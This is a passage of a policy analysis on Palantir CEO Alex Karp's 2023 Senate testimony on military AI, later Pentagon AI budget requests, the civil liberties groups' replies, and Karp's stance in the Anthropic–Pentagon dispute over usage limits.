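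President Trump was clearer, dismissing concerns about rogue AI as a "hoax" on 14 September and criticising efforts to regulate the technology. This is awkward for Karp's premise that America's rivals will not stop, because a Chinese official could reason the same way and cite Trump's words as grounds for China to continue. Trump's response also made an American offer of a joint halt unlikely, and without such an offer it is hard to know whether China would accept one.

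## What did Karp want the United States to do about military AI, and what followed?

Karp wanted the Pentagon to spend nearly five times as much on AI, and to buy it from commercial software companies wherever it could. The Pentagon has since asked for far larger sums, but no known source links these requests to the forums. The senators' plan for AI included neither his spending target nor his main purchasing rules.

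In September, Karp spoke to reporters in very general terms about government support for defence AI. The details are in his written statement for the December forum.

### Software as a military advantage

Karp told the senators that American software, with AI built into it, was the country's "number one advantage" over near-peer competitors, meaning rivals with comparable armed forces. He described this advantage mostly as speed. Good software lets officers see what is happening, work together securely over long distances and change their plans as events unfold, and he believed American forces could do this faster than anyone else.

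This claim is hard to check because Karp did not compare American military software with China's or Russia's, or explain why it mattered more than submarines, nuclear weapons or alliances. The narrower claim that software makes all the other equipment more useful is easier to defend. Karp complained that the armed forces were not taking full advantage of what American companies could already supply.

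Few of the uses he listed involve weapons directly:

- making existing weapons systems safer and more precise, and supporting new ones;
- translating between allies in real time, and speeding up the reviews that decide whether they can share classified data;
- spotting unusual movements of ships or troops;
- predicting when equipment will need maintenance, and managing supplies;
- letting staff who cannot write code analyse data by asking questions in ordinary English;
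- giving commanders a clearer picture of the battlefield, which could spare civilians and help investigators look into possible war crimes.

The last of these is the most debatable. Better information can prevent a mistaken strike, but software that finds targets faster can also lead to more strikes. Karp did not discuss that possibility.

Karp warned that if the United States was slow to adopt AI, it could fall behind its rivals, become less able to deter them, and lose the next war between great powers. Each danger follows from the one before, so his argument depends heavily on the first. He wrote that China and Russia were "rapidly integrating AI into their military operations", but gave no examples.

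### What he asked for

Karp's first request was for human oversight. He wrote that AI should "empower, not replace, human decision-making" and that this mattered most where lives were at stake. He did not say which decisions a person must make. Both an officer who studies each target before a strike and one who approves a hundred at once could claim to be overseeing the AI.

Karp wanted Congress to pay for "field-to-learn" experiments, in which engineers, ethicists, policymakers and users test AI in realistic military conditions and improve it as they go. His model was the Global Information Dominance Experiments, a series of exercises that the Pentagon's AI office had recently revived. He thought they had shown that commercial software could deliver much of Joint All-Domain Command and Control, or JADC2, a plan to connect the sensors and forces of all the armed services. He also wanted military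 commands to have more money and authority to buy commercial AI and adapt it to their needs.

Three other proposals concerned who would get the work. Federal law already directs the Pentagon to prefer commercial products where they meet its needs. Karp first argued that the Pentagon should consider commercial AI when it was cheaper and quicker to obtain than government-owned software. He then proposed a much stricter rule, without mentioning cost or speed, that would require the Pentagon to buy commercial whenever AI software was the core of a purchase and a commercial product was available.

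He also suggested that Congress require the Pentagon to buy software from companies whose main expertise is software. Such a company could act as a "software prime", the lead contractor that brings AI to existing weapons and makes the different parts work together.

Karp's last proposal concerned start-ups, which have to pass security reviews before they can sell cloud software to the Pentagon. These reviews can be long and expensive, so he wanted established companies to take over the most burdensome parts and bring start-ups in under the established companies' security authorisations.

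### What Palantir stood to gain

All three purchasing proposals would favour Palantir, a commercial software company with long experience of government work and its own security authorisations. It also sells the kind of accreditation help that Karp described, under the name FedStart. In 2016 it used the law on commercial products to win a lawsuit against the Army, which had planned to pay for developing a new intelligence system without properly checking whether a commercial product would meet its needs.

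A bigger AI budget would help Palantir too, especially as Karp wanted the extra money spent on commercial software. He also advised the government not to invest in AI models alone, because they need a sound "digital architecture" to connect and organise the data. Following that advice would also help Palantir, since building such architecture is its main business.

Still, there is a good public case for most of this. Private investors have already paid to develop commercial software, so the Pentagon need not pay for the same research. A software company can often supply a basic working version at the start of a project, which lets soldiers find faults early. Start-ups that are accredited sooner can compete with Palantir as well as with older defence companies.

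The duty to buy commercial products is the weakest of the proposals. An available product may not be good enough or worth its price. The Pentagon could also become dependent on a supplier whose software it can't easily replace, and it needs its own engineers to judge what it is buying. A strong preference for commercial products, with officials explaining any exception in writing, would bring most of the same benefits. A smaller drawback of the accreditation plan is that start-ups could end up relying on a competitor for access to their customer.

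### Was only 0.2 per cent of the budget going to AI?

Karp wanted the Pentagon to spend 1 per cent of its budget on AI. He compared this with President Biden's request for the 2024 fiscal year, which included $1.8 billion for AI out of $842 billion, or about 0.2 per cent. One per cent would have been $8.42 billion, 4.7 times as much.

Both of his starting figures match the Department of Defense's *Fiscal Year 2024 Budget Request* (2023), but the $1.8 billion probably left out much of military AI. The department said this money was for delivering AI and machine learning, developing the workforce, and managing and modernising data. It listed another $1.4 billion for JADC2 separately, although Karp treated JADC2 as a job for commercial AI. Counting both gives $3.2 billion, or nearly 0.4 per cent of the budget. AI built into an aircraft or a missile may well have come under that weapon's budget.

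The Pentagon again asked for $1.8 billion for AI the following year. Vincent (2024) reported that when DefenseScoop, a news site, asked what the request covered, officials could not immediately list all the programmes.

Karp's 0.2 per cent was therefore correct as a share of the official request, but it is a poor measure of how much the armed forces were using AI. A small share of spending also does not prove neglect, because software costs far less than submarines. Karp gave no reason for choosing 1 per cent over another figure.

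Congress was already considering a smaller increase. According to Shephard Media's *US to increase funds for artificial intelligence capabilities in FY2024*, the Senate Appropriations Committee proposed adding $281 million to the Pentagon's request to advance the use of AI. That is about 4 per cent of the increase Karp wanted.

### The replies at the December forum

Most of the guests were likely to agree with Karp. *Statements From The Ninth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from Chuck Schumer's office, lists 21 of them. Ten came from technology or defence companies, an investment firm or the aerospace trade association, and most of the others were former officials, retired officers or policy experts. Only two represented civil liberties groups, and only one represented a trade union. Miller thought this forum was perhaps the least balanced of the nine.

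The audience was also much smaller than in September. Besides the four hosts, Miller counted only five senators who attended any part of the meeting. Schumer opened with the need to compete with China and put his first questions to Eric Schmidt. Schmidt and most of the technology companies called for more government funding. Participants said little about the risks of spending more on military AI.

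Some companies wanted more than Karp did. In *Brandon Tseng's statement for U.S. Senate Artificial Intelligence Insight Forum* (2023), the president of the military drone company Shield AI asked for "appropriate regulatory waivers" for AI used in national security, along with stable funding and changes to contracting. Karp asked for no such waivers and wrote that AI needed proper legal and ethical standards.

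The civil liberties groups thought that national security agencies already had too many exemptions. Patrick Toomey, of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), told Miller that these agencies had raced to use AI while "enforceable safeguards" had "barely taken shape". The Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security had published principles for responsible AI, but these were voluntary. In *Statement of Patrick Toomey*, Toomey (2023) called for non-discrimination, equal protection and due process to be central to the government's use of AI. The ACLU warned against a two-tier system, with strong rules for most agencies and sweeping exceptions for defence and intelligence.

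The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, gave the senators a detailed list of the exemptions in existing law and in President Biden's executive order on AI. Some let agencies leave systems out of the public inventories of government AI use. The day before the forum, the Brennan Center had asked the White House budget office to drop the blanket exemptions for intelligence agencies and national security systems from its planned minimum standards.

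Its representative at the forum, Faiza Patel, also questioned whether the technology worked. Patel (2023), in *AI Insight Forum*, reported that the center had found "scant publicly available evidence" that many of these tools were effective, and considerable evidence of risks to privacy and civil rights. Her statement covered intelligence, homeland security and police work, so it does not show that AI fails on the battlefield. But Karp's statement contained little evidence of effectiveness that an outsider could check.

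Karp's position was partly compatible with that of the civil liberties groups. He argued that no single standard could suit every industry, and that the people closest to each one should have the means to write good rules for it. Toomey could accept that an army needs different rules from a hospital, but he wanted the rules to be binding. Karp's approach could leave the Pentagon and its suppliers to write their own rules, and he did not say who should enforce them.

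Matthew Biggs, whose union represents engineers and other technical staff, questioned the cost and called for strict oversight of the spending. He wanted a human involved in every national security decision. He also argued that the government should keep its core capabilities in-house, which conflicts directly with a duty to buy commercial AI.

Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official who co-founded the consultancy WestExec Advisors, was less worried than the critics. She told Miller that nobody was proposing to adopt AI "willy nilly", and that responsible use was a condition for everything else under discussion. She said the aim was to expand quickly while meeting that condition. She also recalled that the technology companies had mostly pushed for reforms to make the Pentagon a better customer.

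Two of the guests gave a less reassuring account in Just Security's *National Security Carve-Outs Undermine AI Regulations*, writing that the vast majority of executives and former officials had called for national security agencies to adopt AI rapidly. Both accounts may be accurate, since someone can favour speed and still intend to be careful. But that intention gives an injured person no legal remedy, and Toomey wanted Congress to provide one.

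### The senators' roadmap

The four hosts published their roadmap for AI policy in May 2024. It is best known for recommending that the government spend at least $32 billion a year on AI. That target came from a 2021 report by a national commission that Schmidt had chaired, and a guest at the September forum had suggested the same sum.

The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group wrote that the $32 billion was for "(non-defense) AI innovation", and Fortune (2024) also reported that military AI would be extra. An NPR report carried by WFDD gave 2026 as the target date for the $32 billion.

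The senators supported more money for military AI in any emergency AI funding bill, but they did not name a sum. Several of their priorities overlapped with Karp's. They wanted the Pentagon to start using its system for connecting forces, make its data easier to share, and use AI to predict maintenance needs. These ideas were familiar in defence circles, so the overlap is not good evidence that Karp persuaded anyone.

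They gave Karp only part of what he wanted on purchasing. They supported buying AI systems faster if the systems had passed suitable tests, but they did not propose requiring the purchase of commercial products or putting software companies in charge of projects. They also wanted the Pentagon to build up its own supercomputers and AI staff, which was closer to Biggs's position.

The civil liberties groups got even less of what they wanted on national security. The senators suggested that committees consider writing parts of the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons into law, but their chapter on national security did not propose ending the exemptions that Toomey and the Brennan Center had criticised.

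### Pentagon spending by 2026

The Pentagon requested $58.5 billion for AI and CJADC2, the current version of JADC2, for the 2027 fiscal year, according to the Department of War's *Overview* (2026). "Department of War" is the Trump administration's secondary name for the Department of Defense. The request is about 32 times the $1.8 billion in Karp's statement, but the two figures count different things.

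The new total includes joint command and control, which the 2024 AI figure excluded. It also includes $46 billion, to be spent over several years, for an "AI Arsenal" of government-owned supercomputers and secure data centres. The table compares the two requests on a more similar basis.

| | 2024 request | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|
| Whole Pentagon budget | $842 billion | $1,450 billion |
| AI plus joint command and control | $3.2 billion (0.4%) | $58.5 billion (4.0%) |
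| The same without the AI Arsenal | $3.2 billion (0.4%) | $12.5 billion (0.9%) |

Without the AI Arsenal, the request is about four times the 2024 one. Even this comparison is rough, because the Pentagon may have changed what else it counts as AI, and prices have risen.

The Pentagon requested $54 billion for drones and other autonomous systems, a separate category. Breaking Defense (2026) reported a similar figure, $54.6 billion, for the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group, known as DAWG, which had received $225.9 million the year before. Adding the two figures would probably count much of the same spending twice. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists $102.5 billion for a broader category, "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy".

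The money for the AI Arsenal has only been requested. It is part of $350 billion that the Pentagon hopes to receive through a separate bill, on top of the $1.1 trillion it requested through the normal annual process, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026). Congress had not yet passed either the annual defence policy act or the defence spending act for 2027 when the Service reported on them.

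The Pentagon explained its AI plans by citing an executive order from President Trump and the need to win an "AI arms race", and did not mention the forums. The biggest item also differs from what Karp proposed in 2023 because the government would own the computers. However, the plan includes extra commercial capacity, and the Pentagon is giving its staff access to commercial AI models.

Palantir has nevertheless done well. It makes the Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images and other intelligence to help commanders find targets and plan operations. The 2027 request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and another system, the Joint Fires Network, but does not show how much would go to Palantir. In 2025, the Army signed a ten-year agreement that allows it to buy up to $10 billion of Palantir's software and services, including some unrelated to AI.

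### Karp and the Anthropic dispute

By early 2026 Palantir was the main channel through which the Pentagon used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, according to Mathews (2026), in *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was 'never a sense' AI products*. This drew Karp into a dispute over whether an AI company could limit how the armed forces used its product.

Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon wanted to use its model for "all lawful purposes". At the end of February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the Pentagon had refused the limits. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated the company a "supply-chain risk", which threatened its business with other customers. Anthropic sued.

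Karp told Mathews that he was "totally in favor" of limits on how domestic agencies use AI, and that technology companies should agree on these limits and impose them on themselves. But he supported "wide license" for the military, because it would be using AI against people trying to kill American soldiers.

He also insisted that the Pentagon had no plans to use these products inside the United States. If so, a ban on domestic surveillance would have changed little in practice. The Pentagon could still object to a supplier setting the terms, and Karp seems to have shared that objection. His remarks to Mathews did not directly address Anthropic's other condition, on fully autonomous weapons, though he had asked the Senate in 2023 to reaffirm the need for human oversight.

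At a technology conference that month, Karp warned that the government would nationalise AI companies if they both took away white-collar jobs and refused to help the military. Gioino (2026), in *Palantir CEO's rant about the Anthropic-Pentagon feud threatening his company was about*, pointed out that Palantir had a lot to lose, because it would have to rebuild some of its military products around other models if the Pentagon cut Anthropic off.

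The dispute exposed a problem with Karp's advice to the Senate. If the armed forces rely on commercial AI, the companies that make it can try to set conditions, and replacing them takes time. Keeping core capabilities in-house, as Biggs preferred, would reduce that risk, though the government would struggle to build a model as good as Claude by itself. Karp wanted companies to leave military decisions to the Pentagon. That protects the government from its suppliers, but any limits on military AI then have to come from Congress, the courts or the Pentagon itself.

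Karp told Mathews that he would favour "very heavy" legal constraints if he knew that China, Russia and Iran would not build the same tools, but he took it as fact that they would.
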